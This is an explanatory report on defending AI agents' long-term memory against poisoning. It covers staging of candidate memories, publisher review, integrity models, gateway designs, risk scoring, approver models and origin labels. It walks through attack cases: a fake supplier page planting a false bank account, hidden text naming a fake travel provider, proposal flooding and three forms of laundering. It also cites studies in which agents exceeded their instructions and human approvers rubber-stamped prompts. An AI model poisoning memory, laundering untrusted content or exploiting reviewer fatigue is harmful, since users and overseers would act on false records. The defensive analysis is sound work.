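"Evidence-first staging" is a description of a design, not a standard name. Related systems use the terms "draft", "quarantine" and "promotion". *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), which describes checking memories against the history they were derived from, calls a proposed entry a "candidate memory write" and the decision to store it "admission". The defence in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) separates untrusted candidates from trusted memory, and only the surrounding software can promote a candidate to trusted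 memory.

These designs are unusual. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found little research on how agents decide what to record, largely because most systems leave that decision to a fixed extraction policy. Researchers mostly study what content gets written, rather than treating the write as the point where a record should first get its authority and provenance.

### From observation to published entry

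The design has six steps:

1. The software saves what the agent observed as an evidence record, an unaltered copy or hash with its source and time.
2. The agent proposes a claim and cites the evidence for it.
3. The claim waits in staging.
4. A party with the right to publish examines the claim and its evidence, then publishes or rejects it.
5. Ordinary retrieval returns published entries only.
6. If someone withdraws a piece of evidence, the software reopens every claim that rests on it.

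Suppose that in March the bookkeeping agent's browsing tool fetches the page with the false account number. The tool saves a copy before the model reads the page, so the model cannot alter the copy. The agent then proposes the new account number and cites the sentence that gives it. The software checks that the sentence appears in the saved copy and puts the claim in staging, leaving the company's trusted memory unchanged.

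The owner, who has the right to publish, sees the proposed account number next to the page it came from. A careful owner would phone the supplier on a number from an old invoice, learn that the bank details have not changed, and reject the claim.

When the genuine invoice arrives in April, the agent's search returns only published entries. The agent finds the old account number if the company published one, and otherwise has to ask the owner. The same happens if the owner never reviewed the claim, so a review backlog causes inconvenience instead of a wrong payment.

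Suppose instead that the owner publishes the claim by mistake and discovers in May that the page is a fake. The owner withdraws the evidence record, and the software returns both the account number and the supplier's opening hours to staging, because the agent took both from that page. If the hours are correct, the owner can publish them again with better evidence. But the April payment has already gone to the wrong account.

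A memory system can also store a staged claim with a note of the evidence that would settle it. *TRACE* (2026) describes a usage scenario in which a system quarantines a causal claim about music lessons because the claim lacks a study with random or nearly random assignment. When such a study arrives, such as one based on a school lottery, the system judges the claim again. For the supplier's account number, the missing evidence might be a call to a known phone number.

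### A sample record

The record below illustrates the supplier's claim and does not follow any particular product's format.

| Field | Value in the example | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence: content | A copy of the page and its hash | Software |
| Evidence: origin | A web page, with its address | Software, from the tool that fetched it |
| Evidence: time and session | 12 March, session 48 | Software |
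| Claim | The supplier's new account number | Agent |
| Cited passage | The sentence that gives the number | Agent; the software checks it against the copy |
| Proposed by | The bookkeeping agent | Software, from the agent's login |
| Confidence | 0.9 | Agent, as a suggestion |
| Type of fact | Payment details | Software, from the record that the claim would change |
| Status | Staged | Software, which changes it only on a publisher's decision |
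| Decision | Empty until someone decides | Publisher; the software adds the name and time |

The agent fills in only the fields that require reading the page. If it also set the origin, it could be manipulated into describing the page as a letter from the supplier's bank. The hash is a short fingerprint computed from the content, and any change to the content would change it. People can use the hash to check a copy of the page, but they can't recover the content from it, so the publisher also needs the saved page because the original may have disappeared from the web.

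*Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) builds the link between claims and evidence into the store itself. Its system, MemIR, keeps verbatim passages apart from the claims that cite them, under the constraint

∅ ≠ sup(*x*) ⊆ *S*

where sup(*x*) is the support for claim *x* and *S* is the set of stored passages. Every claim therefore needs at least one passage, and another claim does not count as one. This would also make withdrawal simple. When the owner withdraws a passage *e*, the software reopens every claim *x* for which *e* is in sup(*x*), without having to follow a chain from one claim to the next.

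Withdrawal depends on complete citations, though. If the agent used the fake page for a claim but cited something else, that claim would stay published after the withdrawal. According to *Memory Is a Derivation*, the citations a memory's writer provides may omit some of its actual support. The paper's audit therefore evaluates each memory twice, the second time with more of the earlier history, and does not count older memories drawn from the same history as independent evidence.

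Restoring an agent's state from an old backup may also bring back a withdrawn entry. *ClawMMU* (2026), a memory-protection design for agents, keeps withdrawn entries withdrawn after such a restore.

The evidence records must also be isolated, since they contain the attacker's text in full. According to the documentation for one copy of vouch, an open-source knowledge base for agents, evidence is harmless and agents can add it without approval. That is reasonable while the evidence stays in an archive, but not if a later session retrieves it as background for a task. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026) makes this distinction explicit by placing raw logs and unreviewed notes in archive-only memory, which the software does not insert directly into prompts.

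### Proposing without publishing

Staging removes the permission that makes an ordinary agent a confused deputy:

- **Before:** read trusted memory, write to trusted memory
- **After:** read trusted memory, propose entries to staging

The page's author can still get the agent to propose an entry, because the agent proposes whatever it classifies as worth saving. But the agent has no permission to publish, so no text on the page can make it do so, even if the attacker completely controls the model's output. A prompt-injection filter, by contrast, has to recognise each attack to stop it.

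The software has to enforce the separation, because an agent told not to publish only by its system prompt would still have permission to do so. A general file tool that can edit the trusted store would also let the agent bypass the separation. Kenneth Biba's MITRE report *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) lists three requirements for software that controls access: it covers every access, unauthorised parties cannot modify it, and its designers can prove that it follows the policy. OpenClaw's exclusion of untrusted memories does not meet the first requirement, because tools can still write to the memory files directly.

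Staging every entry would be tiresome when the owner is just dictating a supplier's account number. Because the owner has the right to publish, the software can treat the owner's request to remember something as publication, as long as it judges the request from the owner's own words. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) works this way. When a user asks the agent to keep the signature settings in a document, the user's sentence determines whether the agent should store something and what kind of entry it should be, while the document's text determines only which of its claims the request covers. A request to remember a preference therefore cannot make the agent store a line from the document as a permission.

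On the MPBench attacks with GPT-5.6-terra, *SAFE-Mem* gave 370 claims the user's authority, 103 of them because a request referred to content in a document. With GPT-4o-mini, it gave 322 claims that authority, 12 of them for the same reason. It rejected another 336 candidate requests with GPT-5.6-terra and 765 with GPT-4o-mini because the user's sentence did not ask to keep anything. The limit on the kind of claim would not help if the owner asked the agent to remember the bank details in a forged letter, because the false number is the kind of fact the owner requested.

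*Make Authority Explicit*, a design note on agent memory, divides the rights further, into who may write, promote, activate, enforce, revise and retire each memory. Under its rules, automatic systems can record events and propose candidates with little authority, while people or reviewed agent workflows approve lasting knowledge when the source needs interpretation.

Staging moves the privilege to the publisher, which also has to read text that an attacker may have influenced. A publisher that approves any plausible claim would become the new confused deputy.

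### Biba's integrity levels

Biba's report gives the older theory behind this separation. It assigns an integrity level to every program and every piece of data. The level of a piece of data reflects how much damage someone could do by tampering with it. For example, many programs may read a database of interstate routes, but very few should change it, because emergency logistics depend on it. Likewise, very few programs should change an agent's trusted memory, because every session reads it.

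The report proposes several policies, three of which lead to different results for the bookkeeping agent:

| Policy | Reading | Writing | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-water mark | Allowed at any level, but the program's level drops to the lowest it has read | Only at or below the program's current level | It can read the page, but can then write only to staging |
| Ring | Allowed at any level, with no drop | Only at or below the program's fixed level | It can read the page and still write to trusted memory |
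| Strict integrity | Only at or above the program's level | Only at or below the program's level | It cannot read the page if it has the level needed to write to trusted memory |

Under the low-water mark policy, a program *s* that reads data *o* has the new level

il′(*s*) = min(il(*s*), il(*o*))

Agents that save notes freely in effect follow the ring policy. In MITRE's report, this policy trades some protection for flexibility and leaves each program responsible for checking what it reads. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, the ring model trusts programs to process their inputs correctly. That assumption fails for a language model that can mistake a sentence on a web page for its user's instruction.

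Staging is closer to the low-water mark policy. *ClawMMU* applies the same rule to derived memories, giving each one the lowest authority of any of its inputs. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) applies it to the agent itself. When the agent reads untrusted data, its integrity drops, and it may no longer authorise a high-integrity action.

Under this policy, a program can lock itself out of data it needs to change by reading less trusted data, and only a restart restores its trust level. MITRE's report calls this "rather disagreeable behavior". For an agent, reading one web page would lower the trust level of everything later in the session, including anything the owner dictated.

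The report also proves that under the low-water mark and strict policies, information can never gain integrity. If a chain of reads and writes leads from data *o*₁ to data *o*ₙ₊₁, then

il(*o*ₙ₊₁) ≤ il(*o*₁)

This would rule out publication if taken literally, because a claim from a web page could never enter trusted memory, even if the owner had checked it thoroughly. Staging therefore needs a controlled exception. In *ClawMMU*, only the owner can raise a memory's authority.

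### Clark and Wilson's separation of duties

*A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (Clark and Wilson, 1987) bases its integrity policy on how companies process data. Companies use separation of duties so that no one can complete a sensitive transaction alone. In a purchase, for example, different people authorise the order, record the delivery, record the invoice and authorise the payment, because someone who could do all four could pay a company that does not exist.

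The same person may still perform different duties on different occasions. A clerk might prepare some payment vouchers and issue cheques for others, but must never issue a cheque for a voucher they prepared. Similarly, a second agent could be allowed to publish to memory, provided it never publishes its own proposals.

Clark and Wilson distinguish constrained data, whose integrity the system protects, from unconstrained data, such as text a user types. People can change constrained data only through certified procedures, and the system records which person may run which procedure on which data. A procedure that takes unconstrained data must either convert it into valid constrained data or reject it.

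In these terms, the web page and the agent's proposal are unconstrained, the published supplier records are constrained, and publication is the certified procedure. The owner may run this procedure on the supplier records, but the agent may not. Under Biba's rules, the agent should not write to trusted memory after reading the page. Clark and Wilson's rules still allow the claim to enter trusted memory through publication.

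Separation of duties in a company works unless the people involved conspire, but separating duties between two language models could fail without any collusion, because the same page could mislead both.

### The ADR-0052 gateway

*ADR-0052* puts a gateway between agents and the store they share in the Trails framework. An agent supplies the content, topic and tags, a description of the source, and a suggested confidence. The gateway takes the agent's identity from its authenticated session and the time from the server's clock. It also limits the confidence:

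stored confidence = min(suggested confidence, cap)

The cap is 0.3 for an anonymous agent, 0.7 for an agent with a verified identity, 0.9 for one with an established record and 1.0 for a human. The claim that a software library is safe, which an agent submitted at 0.99, would enter at 0.7 if the agent had only a verified identity. The gateway can also reduce an agent's trust by up to half if others often correct its facts.

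Each source gets an attestation level that depends on how someone verified it:

- **Self-reported:** the agent describes a source and nobody has checked it.
- **Tool-observed:** the session's log shows that the agent accessed the source.
- **Content-hashed:** people can check the fact against a hash of the source material.
- **Human-confirmed:** a person has marked the fact as verified.
- **SCITT-anchored:** a transparency log holds a hash of the fact.

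An invented security audit would stay at "self-reported" because the log would show no matching activity. The fake supplier page would reach "tool-observed" because the agent did open it.

Shared facts from anonymous or newly verified agents enter a scope called `pending_review`, and ordinary searches of shared memory do not return them. A human or a trusted agent can promote them. The gateway also promotes them if nobody corrects them within a set period, which is seven days in the sample configuration.

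This quarantine depends on the agent's standing rather than on what it has read, which repeats part of Hardy's problem. After a year of accurate notes, the bookkeeping agent could easily have an established record, and the gateway would then let it write the false account number straight to shared memory. Facts that an agent saves outside the shared scope also skip the quarantine, even though the same agent may use them to pay invoices in later sessions. The design also recommends letting agents correct their own facts without quarantine, so an agent could get a harmless entry approved and change it later.

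The gateway keeps an append-only history in which each record contains a hash of the previous one, so that people can detect tampering. The hash covers the agent, the action, the time and the fact's identifier, but not the fact's text, so changing only the stored text would leave the chain intact.

Quarantine and required authentication are both off by default. The developers recommend turning both on in production, but reason that a single user on a local machine needs neither. However, a single local agent that reads web pages can still store a false entry for its own user, as the bookkeeping example shows.

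### FAVA Trails

FAVA Trails, a separate project with a similar name, handles drafts more like software code. Its *Agent memory should be curated, not just accumulated* gives two examples of what can go wrong without review. In one, an agent hit a temporary hardware error two hours into a day-long job and noted that the machine had no graphics processor. It spent the remaining 22 hours on workarounds while a functioning processor sat idle. In the other, a user manipulated a chatbot into an unprofessional persona, and the system saved that persona as the user's preference.

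In FAVA Trails, an agent calls `save_thought` to create a draft that other agents cannot see. It then calls `propose_truth`, and a separate language model checks the draft for contradictions and poor quality. If the draft passes, the software moves it to a shared folder, and other agents can receive it through `sync`. If the reviewing model is unavailable, the draft stays where it is. When an agent corrects a shared entry, the software hides the old version from ordinary retrieval but keeps it linked to the new one, so that people can trace or reverse the change.

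This is staging, but it is not evidence-first. In the project's example call, the agent supplies the text and a source type such as "observation", with no copy of what it observed. The reviewer can tell whether a new account number contradicts an older entry, but would need other information to know that it came from a stranger's web page. *When Not to Write Memory* (2026) makes a related point about its separate auditor, which must examine the original events and not only a summary of them.

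Neither project reports measured security results. FAVA Trails describes two agents correcting outdated references in a shared document. This example shows that the workflow works, but it doesn't involve an attacker.

The nearest measurement comes from *Understanding Stage-Wise Utility-Risk Trade-offs in LLM Agent Memory* (2026), which tested 11 models on two benchmarks and varied how many candidate memories each agent admitted. As agents admitted more, performance on clean tasks rose and then levelled off, while attack success stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Selective admission might therefore keep much of memory's benefit at low risk. But candidates were admitted in the order each model ranked them, without a separate publisher, so the experiment does not show how well staging would work.

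### What the evidence proves

An evidence record proves what content the software received, where it came from, and when it arrived, but not that the content is true. The fake supplier page passes every mechanical check: the hash matches the copy, the copy contains the cited sentence, and the agent's claim repeats that sentence accurately.

These checks do catch a model's own mistakes. The memory server fireweed-mcp, which uses no language model, admits a claim only if the cited text supports it. In its main example, the text says that Priya joined a company in 2019 as an analyst. The server rejects the claim that she joined "under duress" because the text does not mention duress. The developer reports that the server rejected all 46 unsupported claims produced by one small model, but outsiders cannot check this result because the evaluation data are private.

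Whoever submits a document to fireweed-mcp also states where it came from, and the server records that origin without verifying it. Its hashes can be used to show that nobody has altered the submitted text, but not that the text came from the supplier's website. A copy saved by the browsing tool is better evidence of origin because the tool fetched the text itself.

A correct quotation is not enough to justify publishing a claim, because an attacker can supply the page being quoted. vouch requires every claim to cite a hashed source and normally requires the approver to differ from the proposer. By default, though, it approves a claim without review when it can match the claim to a quotation from the cited source.

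The evidence is valuable mainly because it lets the owner judge a claim by its source and effect, as well as its plausibility. For example, an account number may look plausible, but the owner can reject it solely because it came from an unfamiliar web page and would change where the company sends money.

### Staged text in the current session

Staging protects later sessions, but not the session in which the agent read the page. In March, the false account number is in the agent's context window whether or not anyone publishes it. If the owner asks the agent to pay the supplier in the same session, the agent may take the number straight from the page. Compaction can also carry the number into the summary. Staging would therefore give little protection to an agent that runs in one session for weeks.

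Agents may also still be able to read the staged entry. A FAVA Trails draft is visible to the session that wrote it, which helps an agent continue its work but also keeps a manipulated note in use. The copy of vouch mentioned earlier shows every pending proposal to an agent that asks for the list. In the *TRACE* scenario, ordinary consumers can retrieve quarantined records, which are marked with their status. The mark lets an agent distinguish an unproven claim from one that nobody has made, but the protection depends on the model giving the claim less weight. Zhan and colleagues found that models often acted on a claim they should have ignored, even when its text mentioned the source.

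It is safer to return staged entries only to a reviewing interface and to start payments in a fresh session. Publication rules don't affect what is already in the context window, so limits on actions have to cover that risk.

### Presenting published entries to the model

A published entry can be accepted as knowledge, but the agent should not treat it as a command. Zep's *Memory security best practices* describes memory as "evidence for a decision" and advises developers to treat every retrieved entry as untrusted data and keep it out of the system prompt. Hermes and the Bedrock agent in Unit 42's demonstration instead put memory entries in the system prompt.

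The best place for memory entries in the prompt depends on the model's provider. For Anthropic's models, Zep recommends that the agent retrieve entries through a tool call, because Claude treats tool results with the most scepticism. Developers should not fake a tool result for entries they load in advance. If a tool call is too slow for a voice assistant, they can put the entries in a user message and label them as data, though this protects less well. In either case, labels and delimiters do not make the entries safe, since the model can still follow instructions inside them.

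The retrieval software should select published entries before it ranks the results. If it finds the ten closest matches and then removes the staged ones, an attacker who has caused many similar proposals could fill all ten places and hide the genuine account number, even though the agent never sees a false one. Zep avoids this with filters on the server, which can require, for example, that an entry's review state is "approved". The application has to set that state, because a model that could set it could approve its own entry.

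The label must also carry over to any facts derived from the content. When a developer adds a document to Zep with source information attached, Zep copies that information to the facts it derives from the document. It does not do this for conversation messages, so a filter on review state would not work for facts derived from them.

The format of an entry also affects the risk. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* limits the trusted memory that loads automatically to structured entries with little authority. A record with separate fields for the supplier, account number and date leaves less room for a hidden instruction than a paragraph of notes. The agent can express less in its memory as a result, which the paper describes as a deliberate trade-off.

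## Who should decide what gets published, and how can that decision fail?

With staging, a false claim reaches trusted memory only if a publisher lets it through. The publisher can be a person, a fixed rule, a risk score, a second model or a test of whether several sources agree. Developers can also combine these, for example by having a rule send some claims to a person.

| Publisher | What it checks | Main cost | How a false claim passes |
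|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Whether the claim is right, if they look into it | Time and attention | The person approves out of habit or trusts the agent's summary |
| A fixed rule | Recorded properties, such as the source and the kind of fact | Writing and updating the rules | The claim lands in a category the rules treat as harmless |
| A risk score | Several warning signs added together | Choosing the points and handling the alarms | The claim shows too few signs to reach the threshold |
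| A second model | Whether the claim looks supported and authorised | Computing time and delay | The model misjudges it, or the attacker's text misleads the model |
| Agreement among sources | Whether several observations support the claim | Waiting for evidence and tracing its origin | Several sources repeat the same false original |

### A person

A person can do things the software can't, such as phone the supplier. The best data on human approval are about agents' actions rather than memory entries, but the task is similar. In both cases, the user reads a short request and allows or refuses it.

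Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replace the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

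Anthropic published these results to support making the automated check the default. The testers also had less to lose because they worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. The lower stakes could explain a low refusal rate overall, but they don't explain as well why the rate dropped during a session.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who decided on every action approved 96 of 238 requests to take these seven actions (40%).

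In a second group, a model let routine actions through and passed ten to the participant, including all seven excessive ones. Participants still approved 142 of 308 excessive requests (46%). A third group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the excessive requests that came back to them. The comparison with this third group is rough because its members saw only the requests that their own rules returned, and some of them came from a later round of recruitment for that group alone.

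People did much better in Yan's study than in Anthropic's, perhaps because they saw only 18 prompts, written in plain language. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) also suggests that wording matters. It links 105 of the 290 reports it analysed to problems with user review. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of permission prompts.

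*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish a job instead of growing trust, which is a problem for software that learns from approvals. Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, describes a common format for memory operations in which a person can approve each write. An optional feature allows a kind of write automatically once the reviewer has made the same decision a set number of times. If the reviewer was approving writes without checking them, the feature makes that lapse permanent. An attacker could also supply enough true updates to trigger automatic approval, then send a false one.

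### Fixed rules

The software can decide what to publish by applying a fixed rule to properties it has recorded. For the bookkeeping agent, one rule might publish opening hours automatically and another might send the owner every change to payment details. Such rules are fast and take little compute, and the wording of a web page cannot change how they are applied.

These rules depend on the software putting each claim in the right category. If it files the false account number under general supplier information, it may publish the number under the rule for opening hours. The company must also think of each sensitive category in advance, which is the difficulty Hardy found with lists of protected files.

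People also tend to write broad rules to avoid interruptions. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without an approval prompt. In practice, many of these rules allowed almost any command.

### Forcepoint's risk score

Forcepoint proposes a score that combines several warning signs. Faizan introduces it in *Beyond Prompt Injection* with the example of a travel assistant that reads a web page about bad weather. Hidden text on the page names "ABC Travel Support" as the official emergency booking provider, and the assistant saves this as a fact. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled and the assistant recommends the fake company.

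Faizan's scoring engine sits between the step that extracts a memory and long-term storage. It adds points as follows:

- 30 for wording meant to shape later behaviour, such as "from now on"
- 30 for a domain, contact or vendor that the organisation has not met before
- 40 for a contradiction with an existing memory
- 20 for a change to a sensitive category, such as banking details or security contacts

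The engine also rates the source's risk, from low for an internal knowledge base to high for an unknown web page, but Faizan gives no points for this rating. Depending on the score, the engine can reject the memory, quarantine it, ask the user to confirm it, or mark it as untrusted.

The bookkeeping agent's false account number would get 40 points for contradicting the old number and 20 for being a banking detail. A genuine change of bank would also get 60, so the score shows only that the claim needs checking. If the company had never stored an account number for this supplier, the false one would contradict nothing and get only 20 points, plus whatever the source rating adds.

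Faizan includes a short program that simulates the attack and the defence. It uses fixed text patterns instead of a language model to pick the attacker's sentences out of the page, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not show that the attack would work on a real assistant. Its scoring also differs from the proposal. Any memory the user has not confirmed starts at 25 points and gains 25 for each of four word patterns it matches, and the program rejects memories that score 50 or more. "The paper supplier has a new account number" matches none of the patterns, so the program would accept it at 25 points and present it to the user as verified memory. A harmless note containing the word "booking" would score 50 and be rejected.

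Faizan describes the program as "a concept, not a full-fledged attack scenario", while Forcepoint advertises the same research as "Working Exploits, Not Theory". The proposal includes no measured error rates. As TechRadar points out, scoring makes poisoning harder but does not change how the agent treats an entry that gets through. AM-Sentry, the defence from Torres and colleagues, has a similar weakness in detecting false statements.

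### A second model

A second model can weigh meaning and context that a rule or word pattern misses, and it doesn't get tired. It can still make mistakes, and an attacker may be able to influence it.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that approves or blocks an agent's actions. The approving model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's explanations, so they cannot get a bad action approved. It also removes tool outputs, where text from web pages and files would appear. A fast first check errs towards blocking, and a slower check with step-by-step reasoning reviews whatever the first one flags.

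On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the two checks together blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. They missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to clean up some code as permission to overwrite the project's history. A model that publishes memories could make the same mistake with the bookkeeping agent, whose owner asked it to update the supplier list but never approved a new bank account.

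### Agreement among sources

A publisher can also wait until several observations support a claim. A single fake page would then fail, but ten pages may all copy one original. In statistics, if *n* observations have an average correlation ρ, they carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, ten observations are worth fewer than two. If all ten are copies, ρ = 1 and they are worth one.

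GovMem, the system in *When Not to Write Memory*, tries to account for this when agents write memories based on their own work records. For each candidate memory, it does four things:

1. It estimates how much independent support the claim has. It looks for observations that share a source, a prompt or a tool, and for an agent that is repeating itself.
2. It searches for evidence against the claim.
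3. It assigns a scope, because something true of one project may be false elsewhere.
4. It promotes the candidate, rejects it or refers it to a person.

In the synthetic test, GovMem had a false promotion rate of 0.040, compared with 0.597 for a policy that promotes claims because agents repeat them. These rates are shares of promoted entries, so a system can lower its rate by promoting less, but GovMem still promoted 96% of the valid memories. It referred 15.1% of candidates to a person. However, the results don't include the number of candidates, and the test's artificial cases contain the signals that GovMem looks for.

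The real records are harder. People labelled 120 candidates from 79 recorded runs and reports of the researchers' own project, and judged 67 safe to promote automatically. They judged the other 53 unsafe, meaning a person should have rejected or reviewed them. The counts of safe and unsafe entries below are calculated from the published rates.

| Method | Promoted | Safe | Unsafe | Referred to a person |
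|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote whatever agents repeat | 120 | 67 | 53 | 0 |
| Count sources and check scope | 105 | 66 | 39 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 72 | 65 | 7 | 45 |
| Refer every claim whose support is not independent | 61 | 59 | 2 | 59 |
| GovMem | 31 | 30 | 1 | 83 |

GovMem's false promotion rate of 0.032 corresponds to one wrongly promoted entry out of 31. On the 35 candidates held back for a final test, the rate was 0.111 (uncertainty interval zero to 0.375), which must be the same error among nine promotions.

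GovMem's low error rate also depends on whoever reviews the candidates it refers. Of those 83 candidates, 37 are safe and 46 are unsafe. If a reviewer approved them all, 114 entries would be published in total, 47 of them unsafe (41%). Counting sources gave an unsafe share of 37% with almost no human work. The simpler policy of referring every claim without independent support did about as well as GovMem on errors, published almost twice as many safe memories and needed fewer reviews. *When Not to Write Memory* acknowledges this and presents GovMem as a tool for studying the problem, not as an efficient memory writer.

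Even truly independent support is not proof. Among 46 candidates in a smaller breakdown that had it, seven were unsafe.

A further test used records from two outside coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands. Reviewers examined 133 candidates, including 72 that an earlier GovMem policy would have promoted and 11 that had passed a check for verification, and found none safe to promote automatically. In the 11 cases, the supposed verification was usually standard test output, a file listing or the agent's own account of its debugging. The researchers had picked the candidates because they looked risky or important, so the result doesn't give a general failure rate. The researchers also prepared 35 tasks to test whether false memories would change an agent's later judgements, but had not run them.

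### The daily review load

Most of these methods leave some claims for a person, so the practical question is how many. If an agent proposes *N* entries a day, the software refers a share *r*, and each review takes time *t*, the daily load is

*L* = *N* × *r* × *t*

For an ordinary chatbot, *N* is small. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found 2,050 memory entries in the records of 65 ChatGPT users who had each used it for at least 90 days, which averages at most about one entry per person every three days. ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without an explicit request. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) found a similar share, over 95%, in a study of 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Reviewing these entries would take seconds a day, but each review would interrupt the user over something they never asked ChatGPT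 to save.

*ADR-0052* sets a default limit of 100 facts per agent per hour. Suppose a busy agent proposes only that many in a whole day. Participants in Yan's study who decided on every action took about eight seconds per decision, which is enough time to read a request but not to check a source. Opening the saved page and comparing it with the claim would plausibly take two minutes.

| What a person reviews | Entries a day | At 8 seconds each | At 2 minutes each |
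|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100 | 13 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| The share GovMem referred | 69 | 9 minutes | 2 hours 18 minutes |
| Claims without independent support | 49 | 7 minutes | 1 hour 38 minutes |
| The share the GPT-5.5 judge referred | 38 | 5 minutes | 1 hour 16 minutes |

The shares come from the set of 120 candidates and would differ for another agent. If the agent used its full hourly allowance for an eight-hour day, checking everything would take nearly 27 hours. In the first two rows, the reviewer also makes more than 50 decisions, the point after which Anthropic's testers refused only about 5% of dangerous commands.

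### Release by timeout

One way to clear a backlog is to publish whatever nobody has objected to, as ADR-0052's sample configuration does with quarantined facts after seven days.

Publishing every proposal that nobody rejects within seven days treats silence as approval, but silence can also mean that nobody looked. Suppose a reviewer spends an hour a day on the agent's 100 daily proposals, at two minutes each. They can check only 30, so after the first seven days, about 70 unexamined entries enter shared memory every day. A page that leads the agent to propose many trivial facts would increase the number of entries published without review.

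The quarantine also makes objections less likely, because it hides pending facts from the agents and users who might notice an error, unless they deliberately search it. Silence during the quarantine is therefore even weaker evidence of consent than silence during a public comment period, when the people affected can see the proposal.

Automatic release may be acceptable for a museum's opening hours, but ADR-0052 applies the same deadline to bank details. For payment details, the safe outcome is for the proposal to lapse when the deadline expires.

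### The approver as the next confused deputy

When the bookkeeping agent can no longer publish, the web page's author needs the owner to do it, and can reach the owner through the agent's proposal. Suppose the proposal reads: "The supplier has confirmed its new account number." The owner may assume that the agent contacted the supplier, when it only read a web page. If the owner approves the proposal, a stranger's claim enters trusted memory on the owner's authority, and the record shows that a person checked it.

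*memorywire* only partly prevents this. The reviewer sees the original request and how it differs from what is already stored, so a changed account number stands out. The request may also include the agent's reasoning. But the source is an optional field in a memory write, and Munirathinam does not require a copy of the page, so the reviewer may have only the agent's explanation for the change.

A model acting as publisher has to read the page to judge whether it supports the claim, and the page can contain text written to influence that model. Anthropic avoids this by hiding tool outputs from its approving model. That works for many commands, such as sending passwords to an unknown website, which is dangerous whatever the agent has read. It works less well for memory, where the source matters most. Anthropic acknowledges that if the user never named a particular job, the approving model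 cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. A model that never sees the web page would have the same problem with the supplier's account number.

Checking a claim and deciding whether to publish it can be separate steps. A model can read the page and answer only whether it contains the claim. Software can then decide whether to publish the claim based on its recorded origin and the kind of fact it is, without reading any free text. A hostile page could still corrupt the model's answer, but a "yes" alone would not be enough to publish a bank account.

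### Making review manageable

Besides showing the saved source next to the claim, the screen could show the old account number and ask a specific question, such as "Replace the supplier's bank account with one from an unfamiliar website?" The owner would learn more from that question than from the agent's summary. The owner should still phone the supplier to confirm payment details, since a fake page may look genuine.

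Reviewing only consequential claims saves the most time. If five of the 100 daily proposals affect payments or permissions, reviewing them at two minutes each takes ten minutes, which leaves time for a phone call. Deciding which claims are consequential is difficult.

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested when to ask a person to approve an agent's actions. Strict rules had already blocked unauthorised actions, so the remaining attacks misused permitted ones, for example by writing a false report. Asking for approval of only the most severe actions didn't help, because the rules had already stopped them all. Asking for approval when a permitted action drew on untrusted content cut the success rate of the remaining attacks from 23.1% to 8.7%, but it added 0.57 approval requests per harmless task.

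The benefit disappeared when the researchers set the threshold for such reviews above the severity of ordinary writes. Keeping that threshold low and raising the one for other actions cut the number of requests by about a third and hardly changed the harm. Reviewer fatigue and floods of approval requests increased the remaining harm. These results matter for memory because saving a note looks minor. A system that ranks each write only by its immediate effect would never ask about the account number, so the ranking must also account for what a later session could do with the entry.

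Low-stakes entries can go without review if they expire. *memorywire* lets a write include an expiry date, and a separate operation can remove entries by age, type, low confidence or lack of use. The bookkeeping agent could publish a supplier's opening hours at once and delete them after 30 days. A false entry would then be dropped even if nobody noticed it, although the agent might read the same page again and restore it. Payment details need review even if they expire, because a false account number saved in mid-March with a 30-day limit would still be in memory when an invoice arrived in early April.

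## Can origin labels stop a stored claim from causing harmful actions?

Some false claims will get past a publisher, and many agents store claims without one. Origin labels add a second defence. The agent may keep a claim and use it as information, but the claim's origin limits which actions the agent may take based on it. The bookkeeping agent could tell its owner that a web page gives a new account number for the paper supplier, but it could not pay into that account based on the page alone.

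Designs based on this idea stopped almost every harmful action in their developers' own tests. However, the software has to track which of the agent's notes come from untrusted text, which is difficult once a language model has reworded them. The labels also don't stop the agent from giving its user a false answer.

### Three forms of laundering

An origin label helps only if it stays with the claim. Laundering is a change that makes untrusted content appear to come from a trusted source, and Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes three forms of it:

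- **The agent's own summary.** The agent reads the false account number on a web page and saves it in its own words, so the note looks like the agent's own finding.
- **A trusted tool that repeats attacker content.** The agent gives the page's text to a tool the company trusts, such as a document converter, and stores the result as that tool's output.
- **Manufactured agreement.** The attacker puts the number on several pages, and the agent stores several notes that appear to confirm one another.

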